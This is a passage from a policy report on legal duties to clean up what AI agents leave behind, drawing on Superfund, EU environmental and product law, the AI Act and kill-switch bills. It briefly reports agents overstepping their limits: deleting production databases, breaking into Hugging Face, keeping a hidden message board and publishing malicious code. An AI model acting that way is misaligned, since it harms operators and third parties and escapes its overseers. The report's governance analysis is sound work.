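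The verdict on day 91 is still "indeterminate" by Zhu and Wang's standard, because the shop's mail system has no fence and the supplier has confirmed the cancellation only by phone. The operator can reasonably close the case anyway, because the second search found nothing still active, the provider refuses the old key and the packaging never arrived.

The three unknown effects all concern data that somebody may have copied, and the operator can't rule that out even after 91 days with no sign of copying. The operator therefore keeps the evidence and the customer contact address after closing the case, and will reopen the case if the shop's customer data appears elsewhere.

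## Cleanup duties in environmental and product recall law

The web shop's operator spent 91 days on the cleanup without being ordered to, and another operator might have done nothing after 14:00. Environmental and product recall law leave less choice. A factory owner who shuts a leaking valve still has to deal with the chemicals in the ground, and a carmaker that stops selling a faulty model still has to repair the cars on the road. Some of these duties would suit software agents well, but others depend on things that agents lack, such as a fixed site or a list of buyers.

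### Who has to clean up under Superfund

Congress passed the US law known as Superfund in 1980, after the discovery of severe contamination at places such as Love Canal in New York. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the program. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* makes four groups liable when a hazardous substance escapes:

- the site's present owner and operator
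- whoever owned or operated it when the waste was dumped
- anyone who arranged for the disposal of their waste there
- any transporter who chose the site

Liable parties must pay for cleanup, damage to natural resources and health studies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025), courts treat this liability as strict, so the government doesn't have to prove carelessness. It is also joint and several, so the government can claim the whole cost from any one party. A contract can require someone else to reimburse a company, but it doesn't release the company from liability.

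After an agent causes damage, the model's developer, the harness's maker and the operator may all blame one another. Joint liability would help because the repair wouldn't have to wait for them to settle the dispute. For example, Crane and Railway still disagree about whether the token used to erase PocketOS's database could have had narrower permissions.

The drawback is that a minor contributor can be liable for the whole cleanup cost. In 2002 Congress exempted some parties that had sent only very small quantities of waste. A rule for agents would need a similar exemption, or a volunteer who maintains a free tool might have to pay for what a stranger's agent did with it.

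Superfund can make the present owner of a contaminated site liable for its cleanup, a rule that would work badly for software agents. OpenAI's agents apparently left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki, and if Superfund's rule were copied literally, the wiki's owner would be liable for them. The owner could escape liability by proving that an unconnected third party was the sole cause and that the owner had taken proper care, but volunteers shouldn't have to prove that. The cleanup duty should fall on whoever built or ran the agent.

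Superfund's reporting duty would also need to be redesigned for software agents. A polluter must notify a national center when a release exceeds a set quantity of the substance. Agents' effects have no common unit for setting such a threshold, since one dropped database column can matter more than 300 emails.

### Urgent removal and lasting remedy

Superfund separates removal from remedial action. Under the U.S. Code, removal includes measures that take nothing away, such as fences, temporary housing and alternative water supplies. A remedial action is meant to be a permanent solution, such as treating the groundwater.

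Before choosing a remedy, EPA investigates the site, compares the options and invites public comment, but a removal can go ahead with much less review. To prevent EPA from using removals to avoid that review, Congress generally limited removals paid for by the Superfund trust fund to one year and $2 million.

This division suits an agent cleanup. Closing the shop's firewall rule resembles a removal, while rebuilding the exposed servers resembles a remedy. The division is useful because it permits action before anyone knows the full extent of the damage. EPA's *Superfund Solutions Initiative* describes Benedict Park in Pueblo, Colorado, which was due to be cleaned up with a larger area in a project lasting about five years. EPA is instead using its removal powers to start with the park, where children had the most exposure. A rule for agents would need deadlines in hours, because a queue can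 empty in ten minutes.

EPA can also enter contaminated land that belongs to someone else. An agent's operator has no such right over another company's servers, so a law would have to require the host to cooperate or let a public body order it to. Superfund's protection for helpers would be easier to adapt. People who assist under the official cleanup plan aren't liable for the resulting costs unless they are negligent, and a similar rule could protect researchers who find and report what an agent left online.

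Where waste stays in the ground, the government must check every five years that the remedy still protects people. Work may continue even after a site is removed from the National Priorities List, EPA's list of the worst sites. NGWA's *EPA finalizes deletion of six full sites and two partial sites* (2026) reports that EPA removed six whole sites and parts of two others on 20 August 2026 and proposed three more partial deletions. Groundwater monitoring and limits on groundwater use continue at ten sites.

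The shop's published library is similar because copies remain in use after the operator has done everything possible. Periodic review would suit it, although Superfund's five-year interval is too long for software. Superfund's cleanup standard varies by site, depending partly on how people will use the land. A rule for agents can often be stricter, since a log or backup may show exactly what a setting or table contained before the agent changed it.

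### When no responsible party can pay

If the EPA can't find the responsible parties or they can't pay, the trust fund can cover their part of the cost, called the orphan share. For a lasting remedy at a site without a solvent owner, the state must normally agree to pay 10% of the cost. A liable party that ignores a cleanup order without good reason may owe punitive damages of one to three times what the fund spent as a result.

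Taxes on oil, chemicals and company income originally supplied most of Superfund's money. They expired at the end of 1995, and some were restored starting in 2022. Annual appropriations fell from about $2.6 billion in fiscal 1999 to $537 million in fiscal 2024, according to *Superfund*, testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (Gómez, 2025). In 2024 the program could also spend $1.44 billion from the restored taxes. EPA (2025) proposed cutting the appropriation to $282.7 million for fiscal 2026, not counting tax revenue.

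Still, EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* reports that polluters have promised $44.2 billion in cleanup and repaid $8.3 billion in costs since 1980.

Lasting cleanup is slow. According to EPA's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025*, the agency completed 195 removals that year but deleted only one whole site from its list. By then it had deleted 459 of the 1,802 sites it had ever listed, about a quarter. More than 500 sites were still being investigated in June 2026. Gómez attributes delays to newly discovered contamination, technical difficulty, shortages of money and staff, and a lack of responsible parties.

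Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Making Superfund Cleanup Decisions Faster, Attorneys Say* (2026) describe quicker decisions, but former officials quoted in Inside Climate News' *New Jersey Leads the Nation in Superfund Sites* warn that cuts are starting to slow the work. Both may be right, since the construction that follows a decision still needs funding.

A public fund could help when an agent's operator is anonymous or bankrupt, but would make sense only for large incidents. The web shop's cleanup cost $601 plus staff time, and a formal process to allocate that sum would cost more than the damage.

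### Closure plans and money set aside in advance

Superfund mostly deals with contamination that has already happened. Another US law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, makes the owner of a hazardous waste facility plan the cleanup before getting a permit. In the closure plan, the owner has to estimate the most waste the facility will ever hold and describe how they will remove it or make it safe.

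After the last delivery of waste, the owner normally has 90 days to treat or remove what is left and 180 days to finish closing the facility. The owner and a qualified engineer then certify that the work followed the plan. If waste stays in the ground, the owner has to monitor and maintain the site, usually for 30 years, though the regulator can shorten or extend that period.

The owner also has to show that money will be available for closure, a requirement called financial assurance. The owner must estimate the cost as if closure happened at the most expensive point in the facility's life and an outside contractor did the work. The owner can use a trust fund, a bond, a bank's letter of credit or insurance. A company can also pass a test of its financial strength, but this is the weakest option because it sets no money aside, and a company that passes this year may be bankrupt when the site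 closes.

The same calculation works for an agent whose credentials limit what it can do. Suppose an agent can rent at most 50 servers at $3 an hour, and nobody might notice them for a 72-hour weekend. If an outside engineer then needs 40 hours at $150 an hour, the operator should be able to cover:

50 × $3 × 72 + 40 × $150 = $16,800

The operator can't make this estimate without a limit on the number of servers, because an agent chooses its actions as it goes, whereas a waste permit fixes what a facility may hold. The estimate also leaves out harm to other people, which can be far larger than the server bill.

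Certification would also carry over to software agents, provided the certificate doesn't release the operator from later claims. Leftovers can surface months later, as Hugging Face's stolen data did. The 1980 Superfund law would have moved a waste facility's liability to a public fund if the facility had closed properly and up to five years of monitoring showed no substantial likelihood of a leak. Congress later repealed the fund.

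### Three kinds of remediation in EU law

The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 requires a company that damages the environment to contain the damage immediately and then repair it. For water, protected species and natural habitats, the directive divides the repair into three parts.

| Remediation | What the company has to do | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Where the comparison fails |
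|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Return the resource to its baseline condition, or towards it | Restore the dropped column | Nobody can restore a secret that strangers have read |
| Complementary | If the resource doesn't fully recover, provide something similar, possibly at another site | Rebuild lost delivery instructions from confirmation emails | Some records, such as user reviews, have no substitute |
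| Compensatory | Make up for what was lost until the resource recovers | Give customers free service for the time a site was down | The directive requires further environmental improvements, not cash for members of the public |

The directive defines the baseline as the condition that would have existed without the damage. This is a better target for agent cleanup than the state before the run, because it includes edits that others made later. A company that restored the whole old copy would erase those edits and so fail to meet the baseline. The baseline is an estimate, though, and people may disagree about what would have happened without the agent.

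Compensatory remediation covers the loss between damage and recovery, which operators easily forget. Suppose a marsh supports half its usual wildlife for four years and then recovers completely. The interim loss is two years of a healthy marsh. Similarly, a website that serves half its visitors for six hours loses three hours of service. Agents usually harm identifiable people and businesses, who often find payment or a service credit more useful than an improvement elsewhere.

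The EU's Environmental Liability Directive sets a lower standard for contaminated land, where the company only has to remove any significant risk to human health. It imposes strict liability for listed hazardous activities, such as waste treatment. Other businesses are liable only for damage to protected species and habitats, and only if they were at fault. Rules for software agents could make a similar distinction, with strict liability for companies whose agents can change live systems. The EU does not require companies to have financial security, so the public may have to pay for the cleanup if a company is insolvent.

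Countries have applied the directive unevenly. Governments reported about 1,245 cases of damage between April 2007 and April 2013, according to the European Commission's 2016 review. Hungary and Poland accounted for more than 86% of them, and 11 countries reported none. Pollution is unlikely to differ that much between countries, so national authorities probably relied on other laws or disagreed about which damage was serious enough to count. A duty to clean up an agent's "significant" effects would invite the same disagreement unless it included examples or thresholds.

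### Product recalls

Recall law also separates prevention from repair. Stopping sales protects future buyers, while a recall deals with products that people already own.

| Regime | When the company has to report | What the owner can receive |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer products | Within 24 hours of learning of a possible serious hazard; up to ten working days to investigate if this is unclear | Repair, replacement or refund |
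| US vehicles | Within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists; letters to owners normally follow within 60 days | Free repair, replacement, or a refund less depreciation |
| EU consumer products | Immediately | Normally a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund |

A short reporting deadline suits agents because their effects can spread within minutes. The option to investigate for a limited time when the facts are unclear also suits them. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion voluntarily in July 2026, but another company might have waited.

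The remedies are harder to adapt. Recalls are designed for one defect in many similar products, so the same repair can fix them all. The web shop's agent left eleven different effects, and each needed its own repair. Recall law also relies on the owner wanting the product repaired and bringing it in or letting somebody fix it, but a supplier that received a false order has no product to return.

A recall does not repair harm that a product has already done. If a faulty heater burns down a house, the recall covers the heater, and the owner has to claim for the house under other law. A developer that copied recall law exactly could replace every copy of a faulty agent and leave customers to restore the databases the agent had deleted.

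Even when the product is known, many owners never respond to a recall. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for most household goods, put the correction rate at about 65% overall and about 6% for products already in consumers' hands. The overall rate is higher because it includes unsold goods, which are easy to collect. Suppose a company recalls 10,000 heaters, 6,300 of them still in shops and warehouses. If it collects all of these and 6% of the 3,700 in people's homes, it has corrected 6,522 heaters, or 65%, but 3,478 dangerous ones remain in use.

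Vehicle owners respond more often because manufacturers can use registration records to write to them. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office reported that in recalls from 2000 to 2008, owners had brought in an average of about two-thirds of the recalled vehicles for repair. Neither figure is recent, but the difference between them shows that recalls reach more people when the manufacturer knows who owns the product. An agent's operator may have a full list of email recipients but no list of the people who installed a library. A law should therefore require separate completion rates for effects inside and outside the operator's control. A combined rate could look high because the operator had deleted its own servers, even if it had reached few outsiders.

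Software updates make it much easier to reach the owners of recalled products. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent the repair over the internet. In April 2024 the US vehicle regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, after crashes involving cars that had received it. A developer can update its agents just as quickly, but the update may not work, and it doesn't undo what the old version did.

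The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires a company recalling a product to contact every affected consumer it can identify and use public channels to reach the rest. The recall notice must carry the heading "Product safety recall", describe the danger and tell people what to do. It must not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". According to the regulation's introduction, a third of EU consumers keep using dangerous products even after seeing a recall notice, partly because notices are complicated or make the risk sound small.

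These rules would work almost unchanged for messages about an agent's mistakes. The choice of remedies would need more change, because it belongs to people who bought the product, and neither Demir nor the maintainer who dealt with the malicious code from the AI Security Institute's agent had bought anything.

### Corrective action under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act borrows much of its language from product law. Under *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers (the organizations using the system). If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

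Little of this concerns residual effects. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a recall as getting the system returned, taking it out of service or disabling it. A withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A provider could therefore recall an agent completely while its scheduled jobs, open firewall rules and false emails remained. The stated purpose of "corrective action" is to bring the system into conformity with the act, not to repair what the system changed.

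Article 20 also excludes many software agents because it covers only high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and certain regulated products. A general coding agent isn't high-risk simply because it can delete a database. The duty to inform deployers would work well for any agent, since the deployer may be the only one who knows which accounts the agent could reach. It would also have to cover outsiders whom the agent contacted or harmed.

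No provider has to comply with Article 20 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. For systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, the same regulation allows daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover to enforce an ordered corrective action. Such penalties would be a strong incentive to finish a cleanup if the order covered one.

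The European Commission already has a related power over general-purpose models, which include the models behind most agents. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request mitigation measures if an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk across the EU. Those measures might include some cleanup, but the article doesn't mention it. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in *Article 113*.

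### Vulnerability handling under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the closest of these laws to everyday software maintenance. According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Act covers hardware and software that connect directly or indirectly to another device or network. It would probably cover a coding agent that customers install, but might not cover one that runs only as an online service.

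Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to keep a list of their product's software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay, supply free security updates and give people an address for reporting problems. They will normally have to do this for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, explain that a manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The report goes through one online platform to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due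 within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notice for a severe incident.

The staged reports would suit agent cleanup with little change. An operator could send a short warning on the first day, send the effect inventory as it grows and report the remaining effects at the end. The manufacturer also has to tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do to limit the harm. That advice could include revoking a key or searching for unfamiliar scheduled jobs.

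But the trigger is much too narrow. An exploited vulnerability requires an attacker, and no attacker was involved when agents deleted the databases at Replit and PocketOS. Such a deletion counts as a severe incident only if it affected the security of the agent as a product, which is uncertain when the agent used a working credential. Even when the act clearly applies, the manufacturer only has to repair its own product, which leaves customers to repair whatever the product damaged.

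## What legal stop requirements cover and what they should add

Pollution law is based on the assumption that something harmful remains after a factory closes. Most legal stop requirements for AI, however, cover only the halt itself, and the rest cover only part of what a software agent leaves behind.

### "Safe state" in the EU and "full shutdown" in California

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or press a stop button. The system must then halt "in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

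The act doesn't define a safe state. For an industrial robot, it might mean that the arm is still and holds nothing that could fall. For a software agent, a regulator could reasonably decide that a half-finished database change or a queue of unsent messages is unsafe, but the wording also allows a narrower reading in which the program only has to stop without crashing. The power to reverse output plainly covers withdrawing a rejection sent to a job applicant, but it may not cover recovering a database that the agent deleted. The article also requires only that people be able to reverse an output, not that anyone do so.

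Article 26 also requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. Both articles follow the same postponed timetable as Article 20, so neither applies before December 2027. Neither covers an ordinary coding agent.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant ending the training of a covered model and the operation of that model and its derivatives, as long as the developer controlled them. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down the resources a customer used to train or run models. Neither provision would have covered a scheduled job on an ordinary server.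 Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

### Laws already in force

California's later law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and has no shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that incident reporting is common in frontier AI rules, with a 72-hour deadline under New York's RAISE Act and deadlines that depend on severity in California and under the EU's code of practice. A report can prompt someone to clean up, but the developer's duty to report ends once it has sent the report.

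China's rule goes further for one kind of effect, illegal content. Since August 2023, a provider of a public generative AI service that discovers such content has had three separate duties: to stop generating it, stop transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the model and report to the authorities. The rule does not mention other effects, such as queued jobs or rented servers.

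Data protection law also covers part of an agent cleanup without mentioning agents. If the web shop were in the EU, the six emails that disclosed customers' addresses would be a personal data breach. The shop would have to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put those customers at risk, and tell the customers if the risk was high. The law would not cover the 12 rented servers or the faulty library unless they exposed personal data.

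### The bills before the US Congress

None of the federal proposals was law in early December 2026. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

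Such an order would stop a model without cancelling anything its agents had already scheduled. The bill also requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents, which include loss of control of a model. Developers could include cleanup, but the provision doesn't list it as a requirement. The independent organisations that would assess the largest developers could prescribe corrective action for weak risk controls, but fixing those controls is different from repairing what a model has changed.

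The thresholds for government action matter as much as the powers themselves. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. PocketOS's lost bookings, for example, fall far below the $1 billion threshold. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

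Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that it would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. That check might prevent some incidents, but it would happen before an agent has caused any side effects that need cleaning up.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cleanup duty. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. Transformer adds that developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would give developers a reason to limit damage, and would help victims who know about the damage and can prove who caused it. But Sinan Can Demir learned that he had argued with an agent only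 when the AI Security Institute contacted him. A right to claim would do little for someone in his position unless the law also required notice.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In an emergency such as a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or other limits (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (TechRepublic, 2026) raises the problem of continuity for businesses that use the model.

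Part of the continuity problem is cleaning up the work a shutdown interrupts. An ordered shutdown would halt every customer's agents at the same moment, whatever they were doing. If 10,000 companies each had an agent at work and 1% of those agents were in the middle of a database change, 100 companies would be left with a half-changed database, even though their agents had done nothing wrong. The operators would have had no chance to choose a better moment.

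### The kill function in algorithmic trading

A legal stop requirement can cover pending work, as EU financial rules do. Since 2018, they have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue they are connected to. The rules call this "kill functionality". Switching off the algorithm wouldn't be enough, because orders it had already sent would stay at the venue and could still be executed.

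The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client responsible for each order. The equivalent for an agent is a run identifier on every message it sends. Without this information, the firm could only cancel all of its orders or none, much as the web shop's operator could have purged the whole queue but would have lost seven customers' messages.

Trading venues must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and can't do so itself for technical reasons, so the cleanup doesn't depend on the broken system working. Software agents have nothing comparable, since the common agent protocols allow a server to accept a cancellation request and continue the task.

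The kill function cannot cancel an order that has already traded. In August 2012, before these rules existed, faulty software at the US firm Knight Capital carried out more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Cancelling the unexecuted orders would still have left Knight with billions of dollars in unwanted positions, on which it lost more than $460 million. The EU rules separately require firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions if a system fails.

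Trading is an easy case because the venues are known, every order has a standard format, and cancelling an unexecuted order rarely harms a third party. An agent with a command line, however, can create pending work in places that nobody has listed. The trading rule still fits work that an agent sends through known queues, payment services and job schedulers, and this work poses much of the urgent danger.

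### Official guidance and commercial kill switches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers more of the cleanup than the bills do, but its guidance is voluntary. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use. It also recommends safe decommissioning, documented recovery from incidents, and telling affected communities about errors. NIST's general *Cybersecurity Framework* gives more specific guidance on completing recovery, advising organisations to check the integrity of what they have restored and to declare recovery complete only against set criteria. In January 2026 NIST also asked the public how far developers use undo and rollback for agents' unwanted actions, which suggests it had no settled answer.

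Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* the same month. The framework treats reversibility as a factor in an agent's risk and recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data. It also advises organisations to prepare ways of taking a malfunctioning agent offline and limiting its impact. Most of this work happens before the halt, when it is easiest, but the operator must still work out how to handle effects that these measures don't prevent.

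Vendors of commercial kill switches promise less than the product names suggest. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. An operator can use it to halt one request, session or agent, or an entire company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. That is more than stopping the model's output, and more than Okta's product does in one step. The description does not cover jobs that need no further credentials or changes the agent has already made. A buyer should ask the seller whether the product handles either.

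The same article describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop a model even if its operator refused to shut it down. A job the model had scheduled on an ordinary server would still run, because that server wouldn't need a licensed chip.

### Proposals to regulate what remains

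*AI Debris* proposes a 13-step decommissioning protocol. An organisation first defines what triggers a withdrawal and preserves the system's outputs and decision logs. It then reviews incidents, checks whether the system contaminated its data, and looks for work routines that still depend on the system. In later steps, it gives affected people a way to challenge decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, carries out repairs and records the lessons. The protocol lists the evidence an auditor should expect for each step.

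The protocol suits systems that score people or sort their applications. For a coding agent, it starts too late and omits the most urgent steps, cancelling queued jobs and revoking keys. It is stronger on redress, which evidently doesn't always follow when an organisation withdraws a system and accepts responsibility for it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax agency's risk-scoring system contributed to false fraud accusations against about 26,000 families. The agency stopped using the system in 2019, but government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments.

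*AI Debris* also explains why companies would resist the protocol. They would have to write down the evidence most likely to be used against them, while competitors who keep quiet avoid that risk. The paper concludes that regulators or large customers would have to impose the protocol, with some legal protection for honest reports, as aviation has for incident reporting.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting part of the duty into contracts. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), each agent is registered to a responsible person or company, and software checks the agent's actions against contracts written partly as code. If a contract term triggers revocation, the agent loses its authority, every credential derived from that authority becomes invalid, and other participants refuse the agent's requests. A participant that hasn't heard of the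 revocation stops accepting the credential when it expires. The system records when the authority legally ended and when the agent stopped, so anyone can measure the gap.

AULA addresses a legal effect that can outlast a technical halt. At common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can still be bound by the agent's deals with people who act in good faith and don't know that its authority has ended. Blycha and colleagues would have participants agree in advance that a recorded revocation counts as notice. This wouldn't help with people who never joined the system. It also wouldn't reverse a completed deal, although the contract could set the damages.

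AULA applies any notice or repair period in a contract before revocation takes effect, so a 24-hour notice period could leave a harmful agent authorised for another day. The parties should be free to agree on such periods for ordinary breaches, but an operator must be able to suspend the agent at once in an emergency. Blycha and colleagues allow an agent's permissions to be narrowed where a full stop would be costly, which is often a sensible compromise.

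Any of these duties would be hard to enforce with today's documentation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 documents, and only two, both research papers, clearly described recovery or rollback. None of the 17 non-research sources, which included technical guides and governance frameworks, did so. Only one of the 63 clearly described a way for people to challenge an agent's action. These counts rest on one person's classification of the documents. A regulator could fix the lack of rollback information at little expense by requiring builders to publish, for each tool, which actions can be undone, by whom and for how long.

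### A graded cleanup duty

The duty proposed here was drawn up for this report from the cases and laws it covers, and no legislature has adopted it. The duty grows with an agent's access, because what the agent can leave behind depends more on its access than on the company's size.

| What the agent can reach | Example | What the operator owes when the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| A disposable copy with no outside connection | Testing a bug fix | Keep the log and delete or archive the copy |
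| The operator's own live systems | Changing a production database | Stop new effects, list what changed, restore it and record what is unknown |
| Other people or their systems | Sending emails, publishing packages or making payments | All of the above, plus notice, compensation and money set aside |

For agents with live or outside access, the duty has six parts:

1. **No new effects after one hour.** No process, job, message or credential from the run may cause a new effect after that. The operator must also have asked for the withdrawal of anything harmful that is still spreading, such as a package.
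2. **An effect inventory.** A first version is due within 24 hours, with updates until a second search finds nothing new.
3. **Restoration where possible.** The operator closes security gaps on the first day and restores the rest to the state it would have had without the agent.
4. **Compensation and notice where restoration is impossible.** People who need to protect themselves hear within 24 hours.
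5. **A list of unknowns.** The closing record names each gap in the evidence and what it might hide.
6. **Funds.** The operator can show before the run that money for the cleanup will be available.

The deadlines are judgment calls. One hour is too slow for a queue that empties in ten minutes, but a small company would struggle to meet a shorter limit at night. An operator who misses the first deadline because a service offers no proof shouldn't be in breach, as long as that service appears among the unknowns. Operators couldn't meet a legal requirement for full quiescence while so few services can confirm it.

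The duty works fairly well for the web shop. By 14:16, well within the hour, the operator had stopped the sub-agent, the queue and the 02:00 job, and had ended the stolen-key risk from open sessions. But the faulty library stayed up until 16:15. Withdrawing it by 15:00 would have prevented about 521 downloads, at a steady rate of 417 an hour. The duty would have shortened the delay that did the most harm to other people, which the shop had little reason to notice.

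After OpenAI's first cleanup in July 2026, staff could plausibly have claimed to meet the first part of the duty, yet they restarted the security tests without knowing about the agents' message board. The duty should also bar any similar run until the inventory is complete or a named person has accepted its gaps in writing. This rule might have delayed the restart, but it couldn't guarantee that anyone found the board, because a person can accept the gaps they know about and still miss an important one.

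### Who bears each part

| Part of the duty | Model developer | Agent builder | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Refuse output to the run and all its sub-agents | Provide one control that also stops child processes | Decide to halt, and use the control |
| No new effects | Supply usage records that reveal unknown sub-agents | Label all work with a run identifier and pass on cancellations | Cancel pending work and revoke credentials |
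| Inventory | Preserve model records for the run | Keep a complete log where the agent can't edit it | Combine the records and search for omissions |
| Restoration | Help if the model's behaviour is unclear | Supply undo steps and test them | Carry out or approve the repairs |
| Notice and compensation | Contribute if the model was at fault | Contribute if the harness was at fault | Contact people and pay first |
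| Funds | Cover large incidents | Cover defects in the product | Cover the agent's permitted actions |

The operator should be responsible first because it knows which accounts the agent could use and who its customers are. A model developer usually sees only the text that passes through its model, and few companies would want to give it access to their production systems. But an operator can't add a missing run identifier to a harness it has bought, so it should be able to recover its costs from whoever supplied the defective part. The victim should not have to wait for that dispute to end.

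A company can hold more than one of these roles. OpenAI was developer, builder and operator when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it would have held the whole duty. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may clarify what a developer must do before an incident, but a court could decide it without saying much about the cleanup.

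PocketOS shows that three parties aren't enough, because Crane, the operator, owed the restoration but only the hosting company, Railway, could reach the surviving backups. The law should follow the example of the trading venues and require hosts to help. On a verified request, a host would have to cancel pending work it can still stop, preserve records and backups, and state what it can't confirm. Hosts should be able to charge a reasonable fee unless their own fault caused the loss.

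Help from a host also answers part of the objection that operators have no right to alter other people's systems. The duty should require the operator to notify, ask and pay, but should never let it log in and clean up without permission. If an owner can't be found and the danger is serious, a court can authorise someone to act. In April 2021 a US court let the FBI remove malicious access programs from hundreds of private email servers whose owners hadn't done so. The FBI copied the programs as evidence first and didn't fix the servers' other problems. This remedy is slow and intrusive, so it suits a dangerous back door but not 18,000 stray posts on a wiki.

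### When cleanup duties discourage halting

Requiring expensive follow-up after every halt could make an operator hesitate to stop an agent. Suppose an agent is behaving oddly and the operator sees a 10% chance that it will do $20,000 of damage in the next hour. Halting it would avoid an expected loss of $2,000, but if every halt required $5,000 of inventories and reports, waiting would be cheaper.

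The law can remove most of this incentive by requiring the operator to clean up an agent's effects whether the run ends by a halt, a crash or success. Letting the agent run longer can then only add to the cleanup. The operator must never delay a halt to wait for the inventory, the undo plan or approval to spend money. After a false alarm with no harmful effects, the operator should only have to write a short log entry and should face no penalty.

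That reply falls short in three ways. Halting draws attention to a run, so an operator who lets an agent finish quietly may hope that nobody asks for the inventory. Random audits of ordinary runs would reduce the advantage of staying quiet, but they would also burden operators who have done nothing wrong. Delay can also look attractive when the agent might repair its own mistake in the next few minutes, even though the operator has little basis for judging whether it will.

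The most serious difficulty is that a sudden halt can itself cause harm. If an agent is moving a hospital's records between systems, stopping it halfway may leave doctors with neither copy. Telling the operator to halt first and clean up later doesn't help a patient who needs treatment in between. Such agents need a safe state designed and tested beforehand, such as keeping the old system live until the new one is complete. If a builder can't provide one, the agent shouldn't be doing the work. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has ever tested the procedure for government shutdown powers, and operators should have to answer the same question about their own shutdown procedures.

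### Fresh damage, lost evidence and the cost to small companies

A legal deadline may push an operator to undo changes too quickly. During Knight Capital's 45-minute trading failure, its engineers removed the new software from seven servers where it was working correctly. That reactivated old, defective code on those servers and made the losses worse, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An automatic undo script can make the same kind of mistake faster, or delete the only record of what the agent did.

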